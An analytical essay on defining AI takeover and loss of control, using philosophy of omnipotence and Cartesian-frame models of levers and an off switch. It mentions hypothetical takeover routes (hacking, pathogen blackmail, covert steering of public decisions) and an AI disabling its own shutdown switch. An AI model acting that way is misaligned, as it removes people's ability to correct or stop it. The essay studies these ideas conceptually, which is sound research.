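# Defining AI takeover as control over everything controllable: when the definition says too little

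## What people mean by an AI taking over

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event or process after which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, rather than humans, hold decisive power over the world. Encyclopedias usually describe it as AI systems becoming able to override human decisions by manipulating the economy, controlling infrastructure or intervening directly. Scenarios range from a slow economic shift, as automation displaces human workers, to a sudden attack. The theme has appeared in fiction for more than a century. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", manufactured workers revolt. Researchers who take the possibility seriously are usually concerned less with hostile robots than with a very capable system that has a goal its makers did not intend and gathers power because power helps with almost any goal.

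People who share this general picture still disagree about what would count as "decisive" power. Holden Karnofsky sets a high threshold in the essay *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a literal defeat in which AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain every human. The essay explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) reserves "takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. This excludes cases where a group of people use AI to seize power for themselves, or where AI makes the world too complicated for anyone to steer. Bales still regards both as forms of disempowerment, meaning a loss of people's ability to get what they want or to shape what happens.

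Much of the writing on takeover argues only that AI systems might come to hold vast power. Bales points out that human disempowerment does not follow from this without a further argument, and separates three losses that might follow. AI systems might dominate people, which means holding illegitimate power over what they do. The power has to be illegitimate because it would be odd to say that a basketball coach disempowers players by deciding how they train and who plays where, when the coach does so with their consent and for their benefit. AI systems might also incapacitate people, by undermining their capacity to find food and shelter or build a worthwhile life. Or they might disenfranchise humanity as a species, so that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. One of these losses can happen without the others, since people could be well fed and have rich private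 lives but no say in where their civilisation is heading.

Other accounts of takeover do not require AIs to seize power. In *What do you imagine, when you imagine "taking over the world"?*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, one contributor expects AI judgement to become so much cheaper, faster and better than human judgement that AIs make the vast majority of decisions without coercing anyone. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger call a technology "prepotent" relative to humanity if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat on a scale at least equal to humanity's own impact, in a way that humanity could not stop. Such a technology need not be an agent. It also need not be more intelligent than people in general, just as a virus only has to get past the immune system, and it might not control anything in the ordinary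 sense.

### How much power is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most influential attempts to set a threshold. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans, but so could a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. Bostrom does not consider singletons bad in themselves, and thinks a good one could end arms races that independent powers cannot. An AI takeover might therefore produce a singleton, but many singletons would leave humans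 in charge.

Bostrom's concept of a singleton is useful for defining takeover because it requires control only of a domain's "major features," which is much less than everything. Bostrom even allows for a machine singleton that the people living under it would hardly notice, one that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise leaves them alone. Whether something counts as a singleton also depends on the domain, so a world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

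In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An AI could hold such an advantage and never use it. How much of an advantage is sufficient also depends on the circumstances. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have allowed its owner to dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be enough today. The same entry distinguishes domination from destruction because domination may require safety from every existing or future attack. An AI that wrecked civilisation and was destroyed along with it would have caused a catastrophe without dominating the world.

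"Complete" domination can still mean very different things. One contributor to *What do you imagine, when you imagine “taking over the world”?* distinguishes a world ruler with human limits from total control in depth. Napoleon at the height of the French Empire is the example of the first. He could make his brother a king, but might not have been able to stop him from making a bad decision he was set on, and such control presumably gets shallower as the territory grows. Total control in depth would take nanobots, mind control and near-total surveillance. The contributor calls this version cartoonish, but also thinks it is the one to fear from AI.

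### The paperclip answer

The bluntest definition comes from a 2014 LessWrong thread, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, asked for plausible ways an AI on an internet-connected computer could gain control of substantial physical resources. Readers suggested hacking, blackmail with hidden pathogens, and making fortunes on the financial markets. One complained that MIRI was asking for scary stories.

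Some replies depended on what counts as control. The contributor who proposed the pathogens quoted a line from the novel *Dune* saying that whoever can destroy a thing controls it. Another, writing about hacking, pointed to the computer worm Stuxnet, which had allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Nobody could have used the worm to run the Iranian nuclear programme remotely and build weapons.

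One reader asked when an AI counts as having taken over the world, which the request had not addressed. The reader imagined a society in which 25% of people want more spending on proposal A and 75% want more on proposal B. An AI wants A, and A gets the money. Every such decision goes the AI's way, whatever the majority wants, and the AI ensures that a substantial and vocal minority always backs its choice. Hardly anyone knows the AI exists, because it works through many simple components and nobody can point to a controller. People who suspect there is one are regarded as crackpots.

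The question of what an AI takeover means drew two different answers. In the first, control is a matter of degree. An agent's control over a resource depends on how much the resource's expected state varies with the agent's decisions. Someone who decides to raise a hand will very probably raise it, so by this measure they have more control over their body than a prisoner or an invalid does. In the second answer, the test is "total control". An AI that could turn all of the world's industry over to paperclips has taken over, even if it never does so, but one that can only win a subsidy for paperclip makers has not.

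The paperclip answer has two strengths. It depends on what the AI could do, not on what it wants, so a benevolent AI with total control has still taken over. It also distinguishes lobbying, which people and companies do every day, from conquest. But it works badly for the case that prompted it. The hidden AI in the story always needs a vocal minority on its side, and no such minority would support making every factory produce paperclips. By the paperclip test, that AI has probably not taken over, even though the majority never gets its way again.

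### Three readings of "everything that can be controlled"

Under the total-control definition, an AI has taken over when it controls everything that can be controlled. The definition has no standard source, but several of the informal definitions reduce to it once someone asks how much power is enough. One is "complete world domination". Another comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which describes the risk that AI systems with goals contrary to human interests would prefer a world where they are "fully in control".

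Here, controlling an outcome means being able both to bring it about and to prevent it, whatever others do. The *Dune* line does not meet this standard, because the power to destroy a thing is only the power to prevent what it would otherwise have done. The larger gap in the definition is that "can be controlled" leaves open who could do the controlling.

If "controllable" means controllable by the AI itself, then the AI has taken over when it controls whatever it can control. This definition looks empty, because a thermostat that can only switch one boiler on and off meets it. So does a program that can do nothing at all, since there is nothing it could control but doesn't. A small formal model is enough to prove this. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas discusses the same problem in *God's Power*, a part of the *Summa Theologiae*. If calling God omnipotent means that God can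 do all that is possible for God's own power, Aquinas objects, the account is circular, because it says only that God can do what God can do. Alvin Plantinga's character McEar is by nature unable to do anything except scratch his ear, yet he is all-powerful on a definition of this kind.

At the other extreme, the formula could mean control over everything without exception, which no agent can have. Nobody controls the sunrise, since nobody can prevent it, and nobody controls last week's weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* gives the general argument about necessary states of affairs, such as all cubes having a shape. An agent brings something about only if it would not have happened without the agent's action. What is necessary happens whether or not anyone acts, so nobody can bring it about. A few philosophers think God could bring about even what is necessary,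 but it is hard to see why anyone would think so of a machine. On this reading, an AI takeover would be impossible, even if one system held every human being prisoner.

The remaining reading, between the extremes, is that the AI controls whatever anyone could control. A contributor to *What do you imagine, when you imagine “taking over the world”?* gives a similar definition of "absolute control". An agent with absolute control can veto any deliberate action by any person or group, can take any action knowingly available to any of them, and does not lose this ability by using it. The last condition excludes someone who uses up all their power to get a single law passed worldwide. The contributor treats absolute control as an ideal that real cases approach by degrees, depending on how drastically the agent can change things, how many areas of society it can reach, how precisely it gets what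 it wants, and how often it can do so without losing power.

This reading works for extreme cases. A thermostat doesn't meet it, and a machine that could redirect the world's factories against all opposition would, or would come close. But applying it to a disputed case requires specifying what "anyone" and "could" mean. The result depends on whether people are counted individually or together, since a parliament can amend a constitution but no single citizen can. It also depends on whether they have today's technology or next century's, since an advantage sufficient in the year 1000 may not suffice now. Finally, it depends on which human actions are permitted. An AI that humans can still switch off has not taken over if switching it off is a permitted action, but it may have if that action is excluded.

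More detail will not remove another difficulty, which is that some outcomes are within one agent's power only because that agent is the one acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Plato freely deciding to write a dialogue. If free decisions have no outside cause, Plato can bring this about but an omnipotent being cannot. Similarly, legislators can pass a budget without interference from any AI, but an AI can only stand aside and let them. Read literally, then, "whatever anyone could control" includes things that no AI could ever control. Philosophers of religion often respond to this difficulty by calling a being omnipotent if no other could exceed its overall power. The obvious equivalent for takeover is to compare an AI with its actual rivals, but that is too weak, because at any time some government is the most powerful agent in the world without having taken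 it over.

### Why a trivial definition does harm

A definition is trivial if nearly everything or nearly nothing satisfies it, because applying it then tells us almost nothing. Defining takeover as control over "whatever the AI can itself control" is trivial because nearly every AI would qualify, and defining it as control over "everything without exception" is trivial because almost none would. This matters because people use the concept of takeover to make forecasts, write laws and design tests.

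A forecaster asked for the probability of a takeover by 2050 should answer 100% if the definition counts even a thermostat as having taken over, and 0% if it requires control of the sunrise. Neither figure depends on anything about AI. A law that prohibited takeover in the first sense would prohibit all software. Definitions in current use avoid these extremes, though some create other problems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic means of restoring it ever returns. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation is not enough. However, nobody can observe permanence on the day a forecast falls due.

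Testers tend to use "loss of control", the broader term in law and policy for AI systems acting outside human direction or oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies it whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which could include a program that is merely erratic. The review also grades cases more finely, by how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" is low on both measures, "bounded" loss of control is severe but can be interrupted, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. The review also separates active cases, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from passive ones, in which people hand over important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure. A laboratory result at the "deviation" end is evidence about takeover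 only if someone can explain how deviation would lead to takeover.

Passive cases are the hardest for any definition based on total control. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, warns in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their agency. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled groups that make decisions together and then added AI to them. In their account, automation can take humans' place in a decision, AIs can in effect join the group that decides, or an AI with no vote can shape the options that the humans see. The researchers are now developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. They want to measure trends such as how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority has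 become. All three can worsen for years while the AI remains unable to take control of even one factory.

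## Two small models: a pair of levers and an off switch

The formal model used to prove that every agent controls whatever it can control also lets us count what an AI controls and what people control. We can then see how both counts change when someone edits the list of things people are able to do.

### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

The model is the "Cartesian frame", which Scott Garrabrant developed at MIRI. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a frame C as a set A of an agent's options, a set E of the environment's options, and a rule that gives the possible world a · e resulting from each pair of options a and e. The environment is everything other than the agent, including other people. A small frame can be written as a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's, and a world in each cell. It looks like the payoff table of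 a game, but it has no payoffs and doesn't predict what the agent will choose.

A property of the world is a set S of worlds. For example, "Woolly mammoths exist" is the set of all worlds that contain woolly mammoths.

- The agent can ensure S if at least one row lies entirely inside S: there is an option a such that a · e is in S for every e in E.
- The agent can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside S.
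- The agent controls S if it can do both, so Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C).

In Garrabrant's first example, an agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and it either rains or shines. This makes four possible worlds, and the agent controls two sets of them: the worlds with an umbrella and the worlds without one. If the agent can check the weather first, it can also choose to carry the umbrella only in rain or only in sunshine. This information doubles the number of sets it controls to four, because it can now also decide whether the umbrella matches the weather.

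The statement that an agent "controls everything it can control" is trivially true, because the sets that an agent can control and the sets that it does control, in the sense just defined, are the same collection, Ctrl(C). The statement therefore means that Ctrl(C) is contained in itself, which is true of any set, including the empty one.

The definition gives the wrong result when the set of things an agent can control is empty. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post in Garrabrant's series, describes a "powerless bystander" with only one option. The bystander's table has a single row, and one row cannot lie both entirely inside S and entirely outside it, so the bystander controls nothing. Because there is nothing it can control, it trivially controls everything it can, and it would count as having taken over the world.

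The definition does even worse if "controls" means actually settling a matter rather than being able to settle it. The agent who cannot see the weather settles both of the sets it controls as soon as it makes a choice. The agent who can see the weather might decide always to carry the umbrella, which settles whether there is an umbrella but not whether it matches the weather. That agent settles two of its four sets and fails the test, while the agent who cannot see the weather and the bystander both pass.

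### Two levers

Under the more promising version of the total-control definition, an AI has taken over when it controls everything anyone could control. Suppose an AI and a human each set a lever to one of two positions without seeing the other's choice.

| | Human's lever up | Human's lever down |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's lever up** | both up | only the AI's up |
| **AI's lever down** | only the human's up | both down |

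Any set that the AI controls has to consist of exactly one row. There are two such sets, "the AI's lever is up" and "the AI's lever is down". By the same reasoning, the human also controls two sets.

If the AI and the human act as a team, they have four joint options, each of which results in exactly one of the four worlds. The team can bring about or prevent any set of worlds except the empty set and the set of all four, so it controls 2⁴ − 2 = 14 sets. The AI controls two of these alone, the human controls another two alone, and neither controls the remaining ten alone. Those ten include "both levers are up", "at least one lever is up" and "the levers match".

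So the AI controls 2 of the 14 sets that someone could control. If it also gets the human's lever, it controls all 14. Up to this point the definition gives the answers one would want.

An AI that has seized the human's lever has the same table as an AI and a human who cooperate. Garrabrant's operation for combining two agents into a team is called the "tensor". *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* explains it with an AI supervisor that gets a mining robot and a drilling robot to work together by using their override mode to make both robots' decisions. Since partnership and override are mathematically the same, a score of 14 of 14 is evidence of a takeover only if we already know whose decisions the rows represent.

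Now suppose a modeller treats the human's lever as a matter of chance, like the weather. The AI's table stays the same, and the AI still controls two sets. But the AI is now the only agent in the model that chooses anything, so the list of sets that anyone could control shrinks from 14 to those two. The AI therefore controls 2 of 2, a "total takeover", even though the human still has a hand on the lever and nothing in the world has changed.

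The mathematics does not rule this out, because it treats rows and columns alike. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, gives a deliberately unnatural example in the Alignment Newsletter. Shah treats the Earth's atmosphere as an agent that can either trap sunlight or not, while the ice sheets either melt or don't. The definitions of ensuring and preventing still apply. A frame describes what follows if some part of the world can choose, but we have to decide beforehand whether that part really can.

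### The off switch

In the second model, an AI moves a machine up or down, and a human can leave the machine running or switch it off.

| | Human leaves it on | Human switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| **AI chooses up** | up | off |
| **AI chooses down** | down | off |

Both of the AI's rows contain "off", so no set can contain all of one row and none of the other. The AI therefore controls nothing. The human controls two sets, "the machine is off" and "the machine is on". Together they can reach any of the three worlds, so they control 2³ − 2 = 6 sets.

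If the modeller deletes the switch, the right-hand column disappears. The AI's rows are now just "up" and "down", and it controls four sets: "up", "down", "up or off" and "down or off". The team controls the same four. Deleting one column has taken the AI from controlling 0 of 6 sets to controlling 4 of 4. The deletion describes an important event if engineers have really removed the switch, but it is a mistake in the model if the switch is still there.

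What the AI can do matters just as much. Suppose the AI can also disable the switch before moving the machine. It still controls the same four sets, but the human now controls none, because pressing the switch no longer guarantees anything. The team still controls six, because the AI could leave the switch working and let the human press it.

Most people would say that the AI has taken over this very small world. But it controls only 4 of 6 sets, so by the total-control definition it has not. It does not control "the machine is off" or "the machine is on", because it can prevent a shutdown but cannot cause one. If it could also switch the machine off, it would control all 6. Whether people have lost control should not depend on whether the AI can shut itself down.

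| Model | AI controls | Human controls | Team controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sets one lever | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| AI sees the human's lever before choosing | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| AI holds both levers | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Human's lever counted as chance | 2 | not a chooser | 2 |
| Off switch listed | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Off switch deleted | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| AI can disable the switch | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| AI can disable the switch or shut down the machine | 6 | 0 | 6 |

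The permitted interventions, the actions the model counts as possible for the AI and for everyone else, determine the verdict in every row. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes that an agent never loses control of a set when it gains options or when its environment loses them. Deleting something that people can do therefore never lowers the AI's count and never raises the team's. A modeller who forgets a few human options will either leave the AI's share unchanged or make the AI look closer to total control than it is. Forgetting something the AI can do never lowers the human's count, so it may make people look safer than they are.

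Deleting all of the environment's options produces nonsense. Every statement about "every e in E" is then true, because there is no e to make it false, so even the bystander with one option controls every set of worlds, including the empty set, which contains no worlds.

### The meteor

Garrabrant noticed that control is fragile under these definitions. A third version of the umbrella example adds a possible environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now includes the meteor world, so no set can contain all of one row and none of another. The agent who could see the weather controlled four sets before this change and now controls none. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* concludes that "nontrivial agents may be unable to control the world's state", and calls it counter-intuitive that agents should have no outputs whenever their existence is contingent.

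Adding the remote possibility of a meteor to the two levers makes the more promising version of the total-control definition worse than counter-intuitive. It becomes as trivial as the version that the bystander satisfied. With the meteor, the AI, the human and the team each control nothing. Since there is then nothing that anyone could control, the AI counts as controlling everything that anyone could control, and so does the human.

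One remedy that Garrabrant mentions is to look at what an agent can ensure, and drop the requirement that it can also prevent it. With the meteor in the model, the agent can still ensure that if there is no meteor, there is an umbrella. The other remedy is an operation called "assuming". In the formal version by Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, one chooses a subset F of the environment's options and keeps only those columns, leaving the agent's options as they were. If we assume that there is no meteor, the agent's four sets come back. (There are eight if the meteor world stays on the list of worlds, since each of the four can then include it or not.)

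Assuming is sensible, and people do it whenever they say that a driver controls a car. The same operation deleted the off switch. In a Cartesian frame, ignoring a meteor and ignoring a person's hand both mean crossing out a column. Ignoring the meteor is acceptable because it is very unlikely and nobody decides whether it strikes, but ignoring the hand is misleading because the switch is there so that somebody can decide to use it.

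### Who decides what goes on the list

The contrast suggests that a model may assume away accidents, but not things that people could choose to do. This rule would forbid treating the human's lever as a matter of chance, but it would not settle which human choices count. For example, all eight billion people could physically stop work tomorrow, but very few models should rely on that.

Regulators sometimes write the list themselves. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An inspector could test each of these three interventions. A public list also makes it harder for a developer to claim credit for an off switch that no longer works, or for a critic to leave out one that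 does. But a takeover involves control of the world, and this list covers only control of a model. For example, people might be able to shut down any particular model but be unable to run the power grid without it.

Research on causal models has dealt with a similar problem. Scientists often replace a detailed model with a simpler one, for example describing a gas by its temperature instead of its molecules, and they need to know when the simple model is a fair abstraction of the detailed one. One early definition, "exact transformation", requires the two models to agree only about a set of allowed interventions. According to the review *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this definition is too general for most purposes. They propose a series of stricter definitions, in which the relation between the two models determines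 which interventions matter, and then consider all potential interventions rather than only the allowed ones.

Something similar could work for takeover. The modeller would start with a detailed description of what people and AI systems can do, derive the simple model's options from it, and justify everything left out. This would make the disagreements explicit, though it would not end them. For example, the modeller would have to explain why the off-switch model leaves out a working switch.

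#### Cost

A Cartesian frame records which options an agent has, but not the downsides of taking them. Suppose that pressing the off switch would also black out every hospital in the country. The human would still control two sets and the AI none, just as if pressing the switch were harmless. In practice, people might put up with a great deal before they pressed it, and an AI that knew this could take advantage of their reluctance.

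It would also be wrong to remove the switch from the list because using it would be disastrous, since people sometimes accept terrible losses to stop something. Some definitions deal with this by limiting control to what is realistic. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the phrase "plausibly attainable". Within a frame, the simplest solution is to count twice, first with every option people have and then with only those they could use without a disaster. An AI that controls nothing on the first count and everything on the second has not taken over, but people depend on it in a way that a single count would not show.

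#### Probability

Using probabilities seems a better way to deal with meteors than deleting them. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities over environments to future work, but Marks (2024) offers one version in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*. Marks extends the table so that each agent has its own dimension, and defines "manageability" as an agent's ability to ensure a property with at least a set probability θ, given how the other agents behave.

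Suppose that the human in the second model presses the off switch one time in a hundred. If the threshold θ is 95%, the AI can manage both "up" and "down", so it seems to control the machine. If θ is 99.9%, it can manage neither. The meteor no longer matters at any reasonable threshold, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and whether the AI counts as controlling the machine depends on that choice.

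A deeper problem is that a human action can be improbable for very different reasons. People may hardly ever press the switch because they like what the machine is doing, or because an armed guard stands in front of the switch. Marks's measure could give the same result in both cases, although in the first people could stop the machine whenever they wanted. The difference between what people will probably do and what they can guarantee is greatest with an adviser whom everyone follows.

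#### Fineness of description

An agent's control also depends on how finely the model describes the world. In Shah's climate example, the world is hot if sunlight is trapped and the ice melts, neutral if only one of these happens, and cool if neither does. The atmosphere controls nothing in this three-world model. A finer model has four worlds, because it records separately whether sunlight was trapped and whether the ice melted. There, the atmosphere controls whether sunlight is trapped. Likewise, if the lever model records only how many levers are up, the AI controls 0 of 6 sets instead of 2 of 14.

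Some answers stay the same when the description changes. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, another post in Garrabrant's series, shows that when a set in the coarse model corresponds exactly to a set in the fine one, an agent controls the first if and only if it controls the second. "Does the AI control whether the machine is off?" therefore has the same answer in any model that can express the question, provided that the options stay the same. But the share of sets that the AI controls depends on the description. It is 14% in the original model, rises to 29% (18 of 62) if the AI's lever has three positions instead of two, and falls to 3% (2 of 62) if the human's lever has the third position instead. The third position could be as unimportant as "up, but not quite all the way".

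### Total control as the end of a scale

A defender of the total-control definition can accept much of this and reply that the definition was meant to mark the end of a scale, as absolute zero does for temperature, and not a threshold. No real AI will control everything that anyone could control, but we can ask how close it comes. The LessWrong contributor who defined "absolute control" thought of it this way.

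This is a fair reply to the complaint that nobody will ever reach 14 of 14. But it needs a scale, and the obvious one, the share of controllable sets that the AI controls, does not work. Changing how finely the model describes the world is enough to move an AI's share from 3% to 29%. The share also behaves strangely near 100%. Suppose the AI holds both levers and the human can decide only whether to hum a tune. If the model records the humming, there are eight worlds. The AI and the human together control 2⁸ − 2 = 254 sets, and the AI alone controls 110. The human's freedom to hum reduces the AI's share from 100% to 43%.

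A score at the bottom of the scale can also be misleading. Shah gives the example of a big red button that Alice and Bob can each press. Together they control whether anyone presses it. Alice alone can make sure that it is pressed but cannot make sure that it isn't, because Bob might press it. Bob is in the same position, so neither of them controls anything alone. If the button launches missiles, an AI in Alice's place would score zero even though it could start a war at any time. Safety in such a case depends on what the AI can ensure, and the definition misses the danger because it also requires that the AI be able to prevent the outcome.

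Control also does not build up gradually as an agent gains resources. Garrabrant originally claimed that an agent who can choose which of two other agents to act through controls exactly what at least one of them controls. He withdrew the claim after a commenter on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* found a counterexample. It has two worlds, x and y. One agent can guarantee only x and the other can guarantee only y, so neither controls anything. An agent who can choose between them can guarantee either world, and so has complete control. On the proposed scale, an AI that acquired both positions would go from 0 of 2 to 2 of 2 in a single step, without warning to a forecaster watching the scale.

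The end point is also odd, because it is a world in which only one agent makes choices. In Garrabrant's framework, an agent "observes" a fact if it can make its choices depend on that fact in any way it likes. Garrabrant proves that, as long as the environment has at least one option, an agent cannot both observe and control the same set. An agent that controlled every set that could go either way would have nothing left to observe, because nothing would happen except by its own choice. A ruler doesn't have this kind of control over subjects, and neither does a jailer over prisoners, since even prisoners do things that the jailer has to find out about.

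The defence works better if it ranks agents by strength instead of using percentages. In the frames, one agent is at least as strong as another if it can consistently stand in for the other, so that it can ensure whatever the other can. An AI with both levers is stronger than an AI with one, however many sets there are to count. Total control then has a clear meaning, which is being at least as strong as everyone acting together. But many pairs of agents can't be ranked against each other. For example, an AI that holds only its own lever is neither stronger nor weaker than a human who holds only theirs.

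Even where the order applies, its top is far from the cases people worry about. When the AI in the second model gains the power to disable the off switch, it becomes stronger but does not reach the top, because it cannot shut the machine down. The takeover lies in the human's loss of control, from two sets to none.

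## A 2026 definition: control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues approach control by asking what people want to be able to do, and they treat AI as one of many things that could get in the way.

They complain that even people who write at length about loss of control rarely explain what control is. The International AI Safety Report, for example, describes AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control" without defining control. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks at how to detect loss-of-control events from public information, an AI policy practitioner calls loss of control "poorly defined to date".

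*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* summarises four kinds of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes. Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to them, and under intention-based control, it works out what people probably want. Under delegated control, it does what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command. Explicit control can never be complete, because no system can obey the order "Disobey me".

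All of these describe a relation between people and a machine. Chin and colleagues want a broader concept, because people could command every AI and still be unable to get what they need. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook.

### What each clause rules out

They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a non-empty set of such states, much like the sets of worlds in Garrabrant's frames. Whatever sets the goals is an "entity", and whatever it uses to reach them is its "system". An entity can be a person, a company, a field of research, or an AI that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, whether or not the AI is conscious.

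The words "plausibly attainable" exclude goals such as travelling faster than light. Without those words, nobody would ever be in control, because nobody can achieve impossible goals. Reading total control as control over everything without exception had the same fault.

"Reliably" excludes winning the lottery without cheating. Winning this way is physically possible, and people who want to win occasionally do, but only by luck. Chin and colleagues add that chance alone must never be enough for control.

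Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get what they want, but the sun would rise whatever they did. Without this clause, an agent could count as being in control simply by wanting whatever was going to happen anyway.

These limits change over time. For most of history, sending a person to the Moon was not plausibly attainable, but by the middle of the twentieth century it was. The United States set the goal and built a system to reach it, the Apollo programme, which employed up to 400,000 people. A medieval king could not send anyone to the Moon either, but this was not a loss of control, because the goal was not plausibly attainable in his time.

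The definition gives sensible results in the cases where the total-control definition failed. The bystander with only one option is not in control, because whatever that option guarantees was going to happen anyway. The thermostat is not in control either, because a person chooses the temperature and the thermostat is only part of that person's system.

The definition also drops the requirement that an agent be able to prevent an outcome as well as bring it about. Alice, who shares a red button with Bob, can make sure that somebody presses it. If Bob was not going to press it anyway, she controls that goal, even though she could not have stopped him from pressing it. The meteor example is not a problem for the definition either, because an agent can set the goal of reaching a destination barring extraordinary circumstances.

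### What an entity needs to be in control

Chin and colleagues list four requirements. One is that an entity must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. They describe a hierarchy in which operational goals serve tactical goals, tactical goals serve strategic goals, and ideals are at the top. For example, a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight or cancel the trip, each time giving up a lower goal to save a higher one. If the tourist insists on the planned route, they may lose the whole holiday.

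The entity's system also needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. Any of these stages can fail. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle detected a pedestrian in Arizona 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but it did not classify her correctly or predict her path.

Control also requires a wide enough range of responses to cope with whatever the environment does. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of feedback and regulation, called this the law of requisite variety. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a powerful one whose thermostat takes a reading once a year. Only "effective variety" counts, meaning the responses a system will actually use out of those it has. If the owner caps a heater's power to save fuel, the power above the cap is not part of its effective variety.

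Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole. If a driver steals a truck full of parcels, the driver is in control, but the delivery company has lost control over whether the parcels reach its customers.

The requirements overlap, so one failure can have several descriptions. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. This was a lack of variety, because the seal could not cope with the cold. But NASA was also under pressure to launch often, and that goal conflicted with launching safely.

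Applied to takeover, the list shows that an off switch provides little control by itself. A switch lets people intervene, but they also have to notice that something is wrong, agree that they want the machine off, and be willing to press the switch. Marks's probability measure could fail to distinguish people who leave the switch alone because they are content from people kept away from it by a guard. A definition based on goals separates the two cases because only the first group is getting what it wants.

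The account is weaker where the AI is an opponent. Chin and colleagues describe an AI beyond human control as adding more variety to the environment than any human system can handle, which makes it resemble severe weather. Unlike weather, though, an AI acting to keep its power might respond to every new safeguard. Chin and colleagues leave such strategic situations to further work.

They also conclude that nobody can have "absolute control", because no goal is certain, no control loop is perfect, and anyone who relies on others hands them some power. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. An AI that ran the world through billions of people and machines would likewise depend on many parts with goals of their own, so it could not reach the end point of the total-control definition.

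### An agent with modest goals

Chin and colleagues give no general test for "plausible" or "reliable", leaving both to the context and to whoever sets the goal. One reason is that an engineer can require equipment to work 95% of the time, but nobody can put a similar figure on making good art. Another is that what is attainable depends on who is trying and what resources they have. They also want the same definition to cover a national economy and a petrochemical plant.

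These are good reasons not to fix a single number, but weaker reasons to let whoever sets the goal choose the standard. For example, a hospital and a bakery need different standards for backup power, but an inspector could set both.

The danger is clearest in the function that Chin and colleagues use to make the definition precise. For a goal g and a system s, f(g, s) = yes if the goal is plausible and the system is likely to achieve it. An entity is in control if it only ever chooses pairs that give "yes". By this definition, someone who has a kettle and whose only goal is a cup of tea every morning is in control, but humanity is not, because it keeps pursuing goals that fail this test, such as abolishing war and poverty. An entity that sets no goals never chooses a failing pair either, so only the separate requirement that it be *able* to set goals stops a comatose patient from counting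 as in control.

This brings back some of the triviality. A competent plumber and a coding agent that sets its own sub-goals and reliably fixes the bugs it takes on are both in control in this sense. If being "in control" were enough for an AI to have taken over, the definition could not distinguish takeover from ordinary competence.

The definition errs in the opposite direction for humans, who could lose nearly everything and still count as in control. If AI systems ran every government and nobody had a realistic chance of changing this, self-government would be as far out of reach as the Moon was for the medieval king. People who stopped hoping for it, and wanted only comfortable private lives, could still set goals and achieve them. The definition would then count people as in control if they could get whatever they could realistically get, which is very close to the empty claim that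 everyone controls whatever they can control.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a similar problem in defining freedom. If freedom meant being able to do what one desires, people could become freer by desiring less, and a perfectly contented slave would be perfectly free. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared gaining freedom this way to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off. The usual solution is to define freedom as being able to do whatever one *might* desire, not only what one desires now.

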